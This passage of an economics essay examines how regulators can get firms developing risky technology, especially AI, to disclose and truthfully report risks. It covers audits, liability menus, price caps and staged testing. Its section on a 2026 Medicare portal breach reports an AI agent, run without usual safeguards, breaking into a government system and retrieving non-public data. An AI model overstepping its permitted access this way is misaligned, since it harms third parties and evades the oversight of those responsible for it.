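| 3 | 7 in 8 | Delegate | Delegate |
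| 6 | 2 in 3 | Decide alone | Delegate |
| 9 | 1 in 4 | Decide alone | Decide alone |

Accuracy labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped people avoid lemons. Over ten decisions, labels raised earnings by about 36 coins with three lemons and 24 with six. The 24-coin gain roughly offset the doubling of lemons. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, which could easily be due to chance.

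Participants were much worse at judging the market as a whole. Those without labels overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback barely helped. Even with full disclosure, people delegated only 57.7 percent of decisions, while the benchmark is to delegate all of them. They lost an average of 147 coins, roughly a fifth of what they could have earned.

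The sellers in this experiment were simulated and never chose whether to disclose, so it tests only the audience's part in unravelling. The results for that part are discouraging, because unravelling requires people to infer how bad the products whose sellers disclose nothing are from the mix of products on the market, and participants judged that mix poorly. But they used a simple label well, even when it was imperfect, which is an argument for requiring every firm to publish the same few facts. A regulator with trained staff would presumably read reports better than people recruited online.

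### When the harm falls on outsiders

Customers who bear none of the risk have no reason to pay more for a safer product. All four firms would then sell at the same price whatever they disclosed, and even the safest would gain nothing by publishing its tests. This is probably the most important reason voluntary disclosure fails for a technology whose accidents mostly hurt other people, even though customers may penalize a firm for staying silent about poor quality.

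The regulator can take the customers' place by rewarding firms that disclose. Suppose it sets a ceiling of 8 for any of the ten firms that proves it is the safer type, and a ceiling of 4 for the rest. All ten want to go above 8, so the five safer firms will come forward if proof is cheap enough, and the five that stay silent will be the riskier ones. Every firm then ends up at its best level without any duty to disclose, and the whole $20 million average loss disappears, not counting the cost of proving and checking.

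A strict default harms safer firms that cannot prove their safety. If one of the five had no usable evidence, it would be held to 4 and lose $80 million. That averages $8 million per release across all ten firms, compared with $20 million under the best single ceiling. If none of the five could prove its safety, all ten firms would be held to 4, and the average loss would be twice that under the best single ceiling.

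The regulator also needs the legal power to restrict a firm that discloses nothing. Where the law allows an activity unless the government objects, a firm can stay silent and carry on. A default also can't get a firm to report an accident if the regulator doesn't know one has happened.

### Whether a mandate discourages testing

The main argument against a mandate is that a firm that must reveal whatever it finds may decide not to look. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model this choice in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. A firm does not know at first how much its product will harm customers, but it can pay for research to find out and can then prove the result to them. The cost of this research differs between firms. Under a mandate, the firm has to disclose whatever it learns, whereas under voluntary disclosure it can withhold unfavorable results, and customers cannot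 tell whether a silent firm has unfavorable results or did no research.

Firms do more research when disclosure is voluntary, as the four product values show. Suppose a firm's product is equally likely to be worth $80, $60, $40 or $20. Under a mandate, the firm expects to get $50 whether or not it tests. Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all firms test, as in the example with untested firms, so that silent products sell for about $43. A firm that tests gets $80 or $60 if the result is good and, by staying silent, $43 if it is bad, for an average of about $57. A firm that doesn't test gets $43. Testing is now worth about $13, partly because the firm can hide bad results and partly because customers pay less for an untested product, suspecting that the firm is hiding something.

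In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, testing has some value to a firm even when disclosure is mandatory, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. But the firm usually captures only part of the benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as price rises, testing is worth half as much to the firm as to society, so firms do too little of it. Letting firms hide bad news makes up for some of this shortfall. They test more and so report more good news, but the bad news stays hidden. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall, and they found no simple condition that determines which is better.

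Whether disclosure has to be mandatory can depend on the liability rule. If firms must pay for all the harm they cause, customers no longer care about the risk, so mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. Firms still want to know the risk because they will pay for any harm. Full liability works less well for a catastrophic technology, since a firm cannot pay for more harm than its assets cover. If firms are liable only when careless, they take proper care and avoid liability, so they face the same choice about what to disclose as they would without a liability rule.

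The model's case for voluntary disclosure depends on the value of extra good news. But for a dangerous technology, the regulator often needs the bad news most. And when the harm falls on outsiders, customers do not reward good news, so letting firms hide bad news does little to encourage testing.

The law could require the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should also make them disclose the results, but they doubt that it can. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. These gaps remain even though regulators have had decades to study both products. With a new technology,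 regulators may not know which test matters, so the tests that firms choose to run themselves are more valuable.

The strict default largely avoids this problem before release. An untested firm is limited to 4, and so is a firm with bad results, so testing can only help the firm. Once a firm has the looser limit of 8, the incentive reverses, because further tests could only make it lose that limit. A regulator that relies on voluntary proof at the start would therefore still need to require firms to keep testing after release and to report what they find.

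### The Medicare portal breach

A 2026 case shows how long a company can take to report bad news when no law requires it to. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

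Documents tabled in parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). On 10 September, the company emailed the agency that runs the portal, using a public address for security tips. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email.

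OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before reporting, but now thought it better to report with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. For almost three months, the government could infer nothing from OpenAI's silence because it did not know there was anything to report. The victim was also not a customer, so it could not respond by taking its business elsewhere.

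No reporting duty seems to have applied. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the inquiry that they could choose whether to notify the authorities, and both said they would welcome a legal requirement (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). Australia did have new laws requiring firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but experts thought the government might add a similar duty for AI companies whose products *cause* a breach (TimesLIVE, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026).

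Such a duty would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took 83 days to send its email, and for the first 54 of them it may not have known about the breach. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the email forward by 26 days. OpenAI would have had to check its agents' activity sooner to find the breach sooner, and a duty to report does not by itself make a company do that.

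It could even discourage checking, because a company that expects heavy penalties for whatever it finds has less reason to search thoroughly. OpenAI found the breach by going back over billions of past agent runs, and by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviews of this kind. In November the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make reporting mandatory, with legislation planned for 2027. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That would reduce the risk of being penalized for finding a breach, but a company could still choose not to look. In October the parliamentary inquiry had suggested the more intrusive remedy of placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and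 incidents themselves (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026).

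## Checking what firms report

A legal duty to report makes every firm answer, but not necessarily truthfully. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a riskier firm earns $15 million more from a release at 8 than at 4. If the regulator allows 8 to any firm that reports being the safer type, and 4 to the rest, a riskier firm can earn the extra $15 million by falsely reporting that it is safer. All ten firms therefore claim to be safer and release at 8. The average loss is $40 million per release, twice the loss under the best single ceiling.

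A smaller reward for a good report does not help. If the regulator set a limit of 7 for firms that call themselves safer and 5 for the others, all ten would claim to be safer, because they all want to go above 8. Any set of limits that depends only on what firms say has the same effect as a single ceiling at its highest limit. The best the regulator can do is set that ceiling at 6, and then it has no use for the reports.

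Economists call a rule *incentive compatible* if each firm does best by reporting its type truthfully. A single ceiling meets this condition because a firm's limit is the same whatever it reports. Setting the limit at 8 or 4 depending on the report is not incentive compatible. To use the reports, the regulator must make a false one cost a riskier firm at least $15 million on average.

### When a simple cap is the best rule

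The ten-firm example is extreme because both types of firm want more than any available limit allows. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study a case where firms' preferences differ more. They use Baron and Myerson's model, in which the regulator does not know a monopolist's costs, but their regulator cannot tax the firm, subsidize it or check its costs. It can only decide which prices to allow, and the firm then picks the one it likes best. A firm with low costs prefers a lower price than a firm with high costs, so its choice may reveal something about its costs.

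Even so, a plain price cap is often the best incentive-compatible rule. Amador and Bagwell prove this when higher costs are at least as common as lower ones and consumers do not gain too much from variability in output.

To see why these conditions matter, suppose the regulator caps the price at $50 and also bans prices between $30 and $40, hoping that firms that would have charged about $35 will charge $30 instead. Some will, but those with higher costs will raise their price to $40. If higher costs are at least as common as lower ones, at least as many firms will tend to raise their prices as lower them.

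The ban also makes output more variable, which can benefit consumers if their surplus (what they gain beyond the price they pay) rises faster and faster as output grows. For a regulator that values profit and consumer surplus equally, this benefit is small enough for a cap to remain best if consumer surplus curves upward at most half as sharply as the firm's revenue curves downward. Straight-line demand just meets this condition. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For some other demand curves, a cap remains best even when lower costs are somewhat more common.

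If firms could not shut down, the best price cap would be right on average for the firms it constrains. The capability ceiling is set at 6 for the same reason. But a firm with very high costs would lose money under that price cap and would rather close. The regulator must then either raise the cap until that firm breaks even or let it close. For an essential service such as electricity, the regulator may have to raise the cap.

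This model covers monopoly pricing and includes no accidents, so its exact conditions may not apply to a ceiling on capability. The reasoning is more general, though, because it comes from the theory of delegation, which Holmström began in 1977. In that theory, a less-informed party decides which actions to allow a better-informed agent whose bias is known. A monopolist is biased toward high prices, much as a developer that does not pay for the harm it does is biased toward high capability. In both cases, a regulator that can neither pay nor charge the firm has few ways to reward honesty, but a cap restrains the bias directly.

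The regulator learns less from a developer's choice below a capability ceiling than from a monopolist's price below a price cap. The monopolist's price depends on its costs, whereas the developer's behavior reveals little about the harm it might do to others.

### When the regulator can charge but not pay

Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, start from the same pricing problem but let the regulator tax each unit sold. They find that the best policy can be a "progressive price cap", with no tax up to a benchmark price and a rising tax above it.

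One of their illustrations, scaled up to dollars, has 100 potential customers who value the product at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. On each sale, the firm pays a tax of half the amount by which its price exceeds $50. If it charges $60, the tax adds $5, so customers pay $65 and 35 of them buy instead of 40. If it charges more than about $83, nobody buys. A firm with high costs may still find it worthwhile to charge $60, but a firm with low costs loses more profit on each lost sale and is more likely to stay at $50.

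Under a soft cap, a firm that charges more than the benchmark and pays the tax shows that its costs are high. A hard cap reveals less information, because every firm it constrains either charges exactly the cap or closes. A soft cap can also keep in business some high-cost firms that a hard cap would drive out.

Wei and Zou compare three sets of regulatory powers in a market with linear demand, uniformly distributed costs and no fixed cost, where the regulator values profit and consumer surplus equally. If the regulator can neither tax nor subsidize, its best option is to leave the monopolist alone. If it can only tax, it can improve on that outcome, although some firms with very high costs stop producing. If it can also subsidize, it can get every firm to produce the efficient amount.

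Their conditions for a progressive cap differ from those for a hard cap. They require that lower costs be at least as common as higher ones, that fixed costs be small, and that the demand curve and cost distribution have fairly regular shapes. In some markets, the regulator should not intervene at all. This is more likely where demand responds little to price, high costs are common, or the regulator cares little about favoring consumers over firms.

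A regulator could similarly charge firms for exceeding a benchmark capability. This would help only if safer firms were willing to pay more than riskier ones, a condition that also matters when firms choose from a menu of rules. If riskier firms gained more from extra capability, they would be more willing to pay the charge and exceed the benchmark.

### How often to audit

So far the regulator has had no way to check a report. Now suppose it can audit a report, and an audit always reveals the truth. Let G be what a riskier firm gains from a false report, F the penalty, and a the probability of an audit.

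If the regulator discovers the lie only after the firm has enjoyed the gain, the firm keeps G and expects to pay a × F. Honesty is then at least as profitable as lying if

a × F ≥ G.

With a gain of $15 million and a penalty of $60 million, the regulator has to audit 25 percent of claims. If it discovers the lie before deployment, the firm pays the penalty and never receives the gain. A liar gets G with probability 1 − a and pays F with probability a, so the condition becomes

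a ≥ G / (G + F).

The required rate falls to 15/75, or 20 percent.

| Penalty ($ million) | Audit rate needed if the lie comes out after the gain | Audit rate needed if it comes out before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | 94% |
| 15 | 100% | 50% |
| 60 | 25% | 20% |
| 150 | 10% | 9% |

With a penalty of $1 million, the order of magnitude found in some AI laws, audits after deployment cannot deter misreporting. Even a firm certain to be audited would make $14 million more by misreporting than by reporting honestly. Audits before deployment can work, but almost entirely because the firm loses the release at 8. A regulator with weak fines therefore needs the power to check a firm's claims and to delay release until it has finished.

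When penalties are large, the timing of the audit has little effect on whether firms tell the truth. A regulator could also make late audits deter lying as well as early ones by taking back the firm's whole gain in addition to the penalty. Neither step undoes harm the product has already caused.

*Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) derives a similar condition for companies that must disclose bad news to investors. A company caught hiding bad news has to publish it, so it loses what it gained by hiding it and also pays a penalty that is a multiple of that gain. Raising the chance of detection increases compliance more than raising the penalty does, because a company that is caught loses both amounts.

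Suppose a company with the worst news faces a 60 percent chance of detection, and the penalty equals the gain from hiding it. Companies with less bad news face a lower chance, and Franke and Simons's model implies that only those in the worst sixth of the range covered by the duty to disclose will comply. Raising all the detection chances by half brings the worst 44 percent of the range into compliance, while raising the penalty by half brings in the worst third. The companies that still break the law are those closest to the threshold where the duty begins.

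In this model, stronger enforcement leads more companies with very bad news to disclose it. Silence then looks less bad to investors, so fewer companies with good news disclose voluntarily. The total number of companies that disclose falls, but the market's valuations become more accurate on average. This is probably a good tradeoff for a regulator worried mainly about the most dangerous products.

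### Which reports to audit

The regulator can audit different kinds of reports at different rates. In the ten-firm example, only claims to be safer need checking, because no firm gains by falsely calling itself riskier. If all firms are honest, five of the ten claim to be safer, so auditing 20 percent of those claims means one audit for every ten releases.

Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, reach the corresponding result for a firm that reports its costs before the regulator sets its price. High reported costs justify a higher price, so the regulator audits high reports. If the audit finds that realized costs were lower than the report implied, the regulator orders a refund to consumers. In one important case, the regulator can set the price without considering the later audit, although the best audit decision still depends on the price.

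The regulator has most reason to doubt reports that would lead to a looser rule, such as a claim that a technology's risk is low or that making it safer would be very expensive. A firm that admits to a poor safety record may well need supervision, but the regulator has less reason to doubt that admission.

If the audit rate is high enough to make every firm honest, auditors will find no lies, and a finance ministry may wonder why it is paying them. But if the regulator cuts the rate below 20 percent, riskier firms will start lying again. It therefore helps to publicly commit to a rate in advance and choose at random which claims to audit.

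Real audits also make mistakes. If an audit misses half of all lies, the required audit rates with a $60 million penalty double, to 50 percent for audits after the firm has taken its gain and 40 percent for audits before deployment. The regulator can't always make up for missed lies with a higher fine, because a fine deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. Audits can also wrongly accuse safer firms. If the regulator audits a quarter of claims and wrongly rejects one in ten of the honest claims it audits, a safer firm facing the same $60 million penalty expects to lose $1.5 million per release by telling the truth.

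### Who does the checking

Many regulators leave the checking to private auditors. The audited firm usually chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in Gujarat, with the same pollution regulator and over the same period as the inspection experiment.

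Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. No auditor could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

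The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a few weeks and without warning.
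- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. In 29 percent of audits at these plants, the auditor falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously low ones.

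The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and Duflo and colleagues still found an improvement when they compared the same auditor's reports under each. So the reform seems to have changed how auditors behaved, not just which auditors did the work.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

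The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. They have some non-experimental evidence that pay for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. Repeated readings would be less effective if auditors still wanted a reputation for leniency to win clients. Random assignment would not be enough if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

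Better auditing did not get more plants to report. In each year, about 70 percent of the plants with assigned auditors submitted an audit, about the same share as among plants without assigned auditors. Some of the plants that did not submit one had closed or disputed that the duty applied to them, but others took the risk of a penalty. The regulator needs separate efforts to pursue firms that file nothing and firms that file false reports.

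The results come from one Indian state and from pollutants that a trained person can measure in a one-day visit. Auditors of a new technology may have less reliable instruments. Still, the conflict of interest arises wherever firms hire their own auditors, and random assignment and central payment can be used for any kind of measurement.

### When honest reports help competitors

A firm may also distort its reports because accurate ones would help its rivals. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models banks that share warnings about money laundering. Each bank sees only some of a criminal's transactions, so pooled warnings could catch far more. But a bank that flags many customers pays for investigations, annoys honest customers with delays and frozen accounts, and reveals its business to competitors. All the banks share the benefit of better detection,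 so each wants the others to report fully while it plays down its own suspicions.

Ni and colleagues show that sharing can be worse than no sharing if competition is intense enough. The banks' reports become so distorted that the pooled warning system works less well than each bank's own system based on honest data, and the banks still bear the costs of taking part. This formal result concerns voluntary sharing without rewards. Ni and colleagues also assume, rather than derive, that intense competition makes reports nearly uninformative.

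The evidence on mandates comes from a simulation with artificial data on 1.4 million transactions in seven markets. Without any sharing, welfare was 53.7 percent of the best achievable level. Mandatory sharing without rewards raised it to only 56.4 percent, less than the 61.8 percent under voluntary sharing, which five of the seven markets joined. Rewards for accurate reports raised welfare to 87.3 percent.

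These figures depend heavily on the model, but the mechanism seems plausible for other technologies. A developer that reports a new hazard may help its competitors avoid it and make its own customers nervous. Confidential filing can keep the details from competitors, but an honest report can still lead to an investigation or a delayed release.

### What an audit can verify

The audit conditions assume that someone can establish whether a report was true. This is realistic for only some of what a regulator wants to know.

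| Information | How the regulator can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Repeat a random sample of the tests | Whether the tests measure the danger that matters |
| Past incidents | Examine logs, question staff, compare victims' reports | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Past safety spending | Inspect invoices and payrolls | Whether the money made the product safer |
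| Future safety costs | Compare the forecast with later spending | Whether the firm lied or was simply wrong |
| Chance of a catastrophe | Review the data and reasoning behind the estimate | The true probability |

A firm's forecast of its safety costs is hard to check when the firm makes it, but the regulator can later compare it with actual costs, as it does under Baron and Besanko's refund. The firm could still spend wastefully to make an inflated forecast come true, so the auditor has to check what the money bought as well as how much the firm spent.

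Probabilities are harder, but if the same kind of event happens often enough, a regulator can reward firms for estimating them honestly. Ni and colleagues use a *scoring rule*, which pays a bank according to how close its stated probability was to what actually happened. In their main version, the score is

1 − (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the transaction proves to be criminal and 0 if it does not. A bank that believes the chance is 70 percent expects a score of 0.79 if it says so. If it says 56 percent to avoid trouble, it expects about 0.77. No other answer gives a higher expected score than the honest one. The method needs the truth to come out eventually in enough cases, and whether it comes out must not depend on what the bank reported.

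Catastrophes are too rare for this scoring rule to deter false reports. Suppose a developer believes that its product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one and reports 1 in 10,000. Even if the regulator paid $1 billion times the score, the false report would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $810, far too little to offset a gain of $15 million. Other scoring rules penalize such an understatement more heavily, but mainly through what the developer would owe after a catastrophe, when it might be unable to pay.

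Audits are little better at checking a bare estimate. If auditors checked every claim but could prove dishonesty in only one false estimate out of ten, the penalty needed to deter lying would be at least $135 million if the firm were caught before deployment, or $150 million if it were caught after making its gain. The best evidence would probably be a document in which the firm's own staff gave a much higher figure, but a firm that expects auditors to look for such documents may avoid writing them.

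A regulator should therefore not loosen a firm's limit in return for an estimate alone. It could instead allow 8 to firms that pass specified tests, have a clean incident record and can show that certain safeguards work, all of which an auditor can check. Some riskier firms may still qualify, because passing the tests is not the same as being safe. Each riskier firm that qualified would add $8 million to the average loss per release. With one or two, the loss would still be below the $20 million under the best single ceiling. With three, it would be $24 million, and the single ceiling would be better even before counting the cost of the audits.

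## Letting firms reveal themselves by choosing a rule

Auditors can rarely prove that a firm lied about the chance of a catastrophe. But if the firm must stake its own money on that chance, its decision may reveal what it believes. A regulator can use this by offering every firm the same *menu* of rules to choose from. If the menu is well designed, each type of firm prefers a different rule, so its choice reveals its type.

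### What it costs to learn a firm's costs

Baron and Myerson's policy must ensure that the firm never makes a loss and never gains by misstating its costs. Subject to these two conditions, the regulator maximizes a weighted sum of consumer surplus and profit. A simplified example with two possible costs shows the effect of these conditions.

Suppose a firm's cost of making a product is equally likely to be $20 or $40 a unit, and only the firm knows which. The value of an extra unit to consumers falls in a straight line, from $100 at the start to nothing at 100 units. The regulator decides how many units the firm makes and how much to pay the firm in total. If the regulator knew the cost, it would order units until the last one was worth what it cost to make. It would order 80 units for $1,600 if the cost was low, and 60 units for $2,400 if it was high.

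If the regulator takes the firm's word for its costs, a low-cost firm will claim to have high costs. It will then make 60 units for $1,200 and keep the other $1,200. To get the truth, the regulator has to let the firm earn just as much by admitting its costs are low. This $1,200 is an *information rent*, the advantage a regulator must leave to some firms so that they reveal their type.

The rent equals the $20 difference in unit cost times the number of units a high-cost firm would make, so the regulator can reduce the rent by ordering fewer units from a high-cost firm. If it cares only about consumers, its best order from that firm is 40 units instead of 60. The smaller order loses $200 of value when costs are high but saves $400 of rent when they are low.

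| Contract | Units | Payment | Profit if cost is $20 | Profit if cost is $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for a low-cost firm | 80 | $2,400 | $800 | –$800 |
| Meant for a high-cost firm | 40 | $1,600 | $800 | $0 |

A low-cost firm does equally well under either contract, so an extra dollar would make it choose the one meant for it. It still produces the efficient amount, while a high-cost firm produces too little. Once a firm has chosen the smaller contract, the regulator knows that its costs are high and would like to order more. But if low-cost firms expected that, they would choose the smaller contract too, so the regulator has to commit in advance to an inefficiently small order. If the regulator valued profit as highly as consumer surplus, it would not mind leaving low-cost firms extra profit and would have no reason to distort the order.

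### Two options for the ten firms

In the ten-firm example, the regulator wants to learn about risk. Suppose it offers every firm two options, again with invented figures:

- Option A allows a capability of 8, but the firm must pay $200 million if its product causes an accident.
- Option B allows a capability of 4 and carries no such liability.

At level 8, a safer firm has a 1 percent chance of an accident and a riskier firm has a 10 percent chance. Both types earn $15 million more by releasing at level 8 than at level 4. Option A therefore costs a safer firm $2 million on average, leaving it $13 million better off than under option B. It costs a riskier firm an average of $20 million, more than the $15 million it would gain. Safer firms therefore choose A and riskier firms choose B, so every firm ends up at its best level without having to report its risk. This eliminates the $20 million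 uniformity loss, before counting the cost of running the menu.

The regulator can set the liability anywhere between $150 million and $1,500 million. Riskier firms avoid option A if 10 percent of the liability is more than $15 million, and safer firms accept it if 1 percent of the liability is less than $15 million. A higher figure within that range mainly reduces what safer firms gain. At $1,400 million, a safer firm would be only $1 million better off under A. Unlike Baron and Myerson's regulator, this one does not need to distort anyone's output to limit the rent, because the liability falls most heavily on the firms that might imitate the safer ones.

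The regulator has to measure capability, notice accidents, trace them to the right firm and collect the money. It also needs to know roughly how likely each type of firm is to have an accident, but it doesn't need to know which type a particular firm is.

The firms have to know their own risk. If a riskier firm thinks its chance of an accident is 5 percent, it expects option A to cost $10 million, so it chooses that option. The regulator would then need to set the liability above $300 million to separate the firms. If the riskier firms think they are as safe as the safer ones, no liability will separate them.

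The menu also fails if firms cannot pay what they owe. If no firm can pay more than $100 million, option A costs a riskier firm an average of $10 million, even if the law requires it to pay more. All ten firms choose A, and the average loss rises to $40 million per release.

### Ofgem's menu for energy networks

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a menu to deal with hidden costs when it set price controls for gas and electricity networks. Under its *information quality incentive*, each company forecast its spending needs, and Ofgem made its own estimate. The company's forecast affected its spending allowance, its share of any saving or overrun, and an upfront reward or penalty. The allowance gave 75% weight to Ofgem's estimate and 25% to the company's forecast. According to the trade magazine Utility Week, companies whose plans Ofgem approved at the first assessment skipped this stage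 and kept a larger share of any savings.

The simplified matrix below uses invented figures but follows the 75/25 rule. Ofgem's estimate is £100 million. A company that forecasts £100 million gets £2 million up front and an allowance of £100 million, and it keeps half of any saving or pays half of any overrun. If it forecasts £120 million, its allowance rises to £105 million, but it pays £1 million up front and its share of any saving or overrun falls to 40 percent. The terms for a forecast of £110 million are in between. Each cell shows the company's total gain or loss in millions of pounds.

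| What the company eventually spends | Forecast of £100 million | Forecast of £110 million | Forecast of £120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | **2.00** | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| £110 million | –3.00 | **–2.75** | –3.00 |
| £120 million | –8.00 | –7.25 | **–7.00** |

In each row, the company does best if its forecast matches its spending. A company that expects to spend little wants to keep a large share of its savings, while one that expects to spend a lot would rather bear a small share of the overrun, even though it has to pay for that up front. The matrix has a drawback similar to the waste in Baron and Myerson's policy. A company with a high forecast keeps only 40 pence of each pound it saves, so it has less reason to economize.

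The scheme also left some companies with information rents. Frontier Economics' *Incentive implications of Ofgem's outperformance wedge* uses the term "informational wedge" for the extra return investors can earn when a company beats its targets. A regulator with full information would set targets that the company could meet but not beat.

Ofgem's *Business plans and totex incentive workshop* (2018; "totex" means total expenditure) considered ways to make the scheme simpler and less sensitive to companies' own forecasts. The options included dropping the 75/25 rule, publishing a matrix in advance and penalizing inaccurate forecasts more heavily. Publishing the matrix seems particularly important, because companies can respond to it only if they know what is in it.

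A company also has a reason to inflate its forecast if doing so raises the regulator's estimate. Suppose a company that will spend £110 million raises its forecast to £120 million, and this moves Ofgem's estimate from £100 million to £101 million. With the matrix scaled to the new estimate, the company loses about £2.5 million instead of £2.75 million. Any regulator that has to check companies' forecasts against figures from the same industry faces this danger.

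For the next electricity distribution control, Ofgem proposed to set each company's share of savings according to Ofgem's confidence in the cost estimate, and to reward ambitious, high-quality business plans, as the consultancy Oxera (2020) reported. This gave Ofgem's judgment a larger role. In a later round of controls, six of eight companies earned rewards for their plans, according to Oxera (2025). Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending that companies requested in that round, and 84 percent in the one before. The gap suggests that the two sides still disagree a lot about costs, but it does not prove that the companies padded their plans, since Ofgem may have been too strict. Ofgem's criticisms of the old incentive also do not show that it failed to improve forecasts, which would take a comparison with similar companies that did not face it.

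### Transparency or liability

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 opinion article, the Harvard economist Fryer proposes a menu for AI companies. According to a summary by aritang, Fryer says the AI laws of Illinois, New York and the European Union impose the same burdens on everyone and produce paperwork without revealing anything. Whether that criticism is fair depends on what the laws require, but the menu could be useful even if it is too harsh.

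Fryer would let each company choose between two tracks. Track A offers lighter compliance to companies that open themselves fully to a certified auditor. Track B requires no transparency but makes the company strictly liable, meaning it pays for harm whether or not it was careless, with penalties equal to the cost to society. Full transparency should do little harm to a safe company but ruin one with something to hide, so risky companies should choose track B.

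Track A requires someone who can recognize a dangerous product when the company opens its files. Track B requires a court or regulator that can observe the harm, trace it to a company and estimate its cost in dollars, and the company must be able to pay. A riskier firm that owns only $100 million would still release at 8, just as it would under option A. The firms might still sort themselves as Fryer intends, but the riskier ones would be in the track where nobody examines their products.

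Other proposals protect developers from liability if they accept oversight measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this approach the "carrot". *Liability for Misuse of Models* discusses a version by the policy writer Dean Ball, in which developers could choose to be certified by a private body. Certified developers would be protected from liability for other people's misuse of their models but would remain liable for harm from their own use.

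Immunity is worth most to the firms most likely to cause harm. In the ten-firm example, relief from a $200 million liability is worth $2 million to a safer firm and $20 million to a riskier one. If certification cost both types the same, riskier firms would be more eager to apply. The offer of immunity therefore doesn't select for safer firms, and the certifier has to do all the screening.

Alfago, Klick and Mungan (2026), in *Punishment Menus*, propose a different menu, which lets people choose between rare audits with high penalties and frequent audits with low ones. In their model, people who are unlikely to break the rules choose the rare audits, and likely offenders choose the frequent ones. The menu reduces the total cost of auditing and improves deterrence. Under Fryer's menu, by contrast, the safer firms choose closer scrutiny. Fryer's menu seems better suited to dangers that auditors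 can detect beforehand, while a punishment menu needs penalties that offenders can pay.

### Testing before deciding

Offering firms a menu of rules cannot reveal what they do not know. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) considers a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator about the harm its product will do to outsiders. The regulator cannot observe exactly how optimistic the developer is.

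Taxes work badly in this situation. A tax on actual damage has little effect on a developer who expects to cause none. A tax on expected damage could in principle correct for optimism by charging optimists more, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy has two stages. If the regulator thinks the expected harm is low enough, it immediately allows a full release. Otherwise it limits the product to a test group, then uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or order a withdrawal. A larger test is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm.

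Suppose a product has 10 million potential users, and a test on 1 million of them would be certain to produce information. In this version of the model, a smaller test's chance of producing information is the square root of its size as a fraction of 1 million, so a test on 250,000 users has a 50 percent chance. The regulator compares the expected future benefit of the information, per potential user, with the net cost of adding one person to the test. If the benefit is a tenth of the cost, the best test has 250,000 users. A developer who thinks the benefit is a fifth of the cost would test on the full million, so the regulator has to enforce the limit. If the test produces no information, the regulator orders a withdrawal.

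In the model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome as judged by the regulator's beliefs. It also works when firms have limited liability, because it does not rely on penalties after harm occurs. The regulator must be able to see the test results and control the number of users, but it does not need to know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues stress that the test creates information that neither side had, rather than sorting firms.

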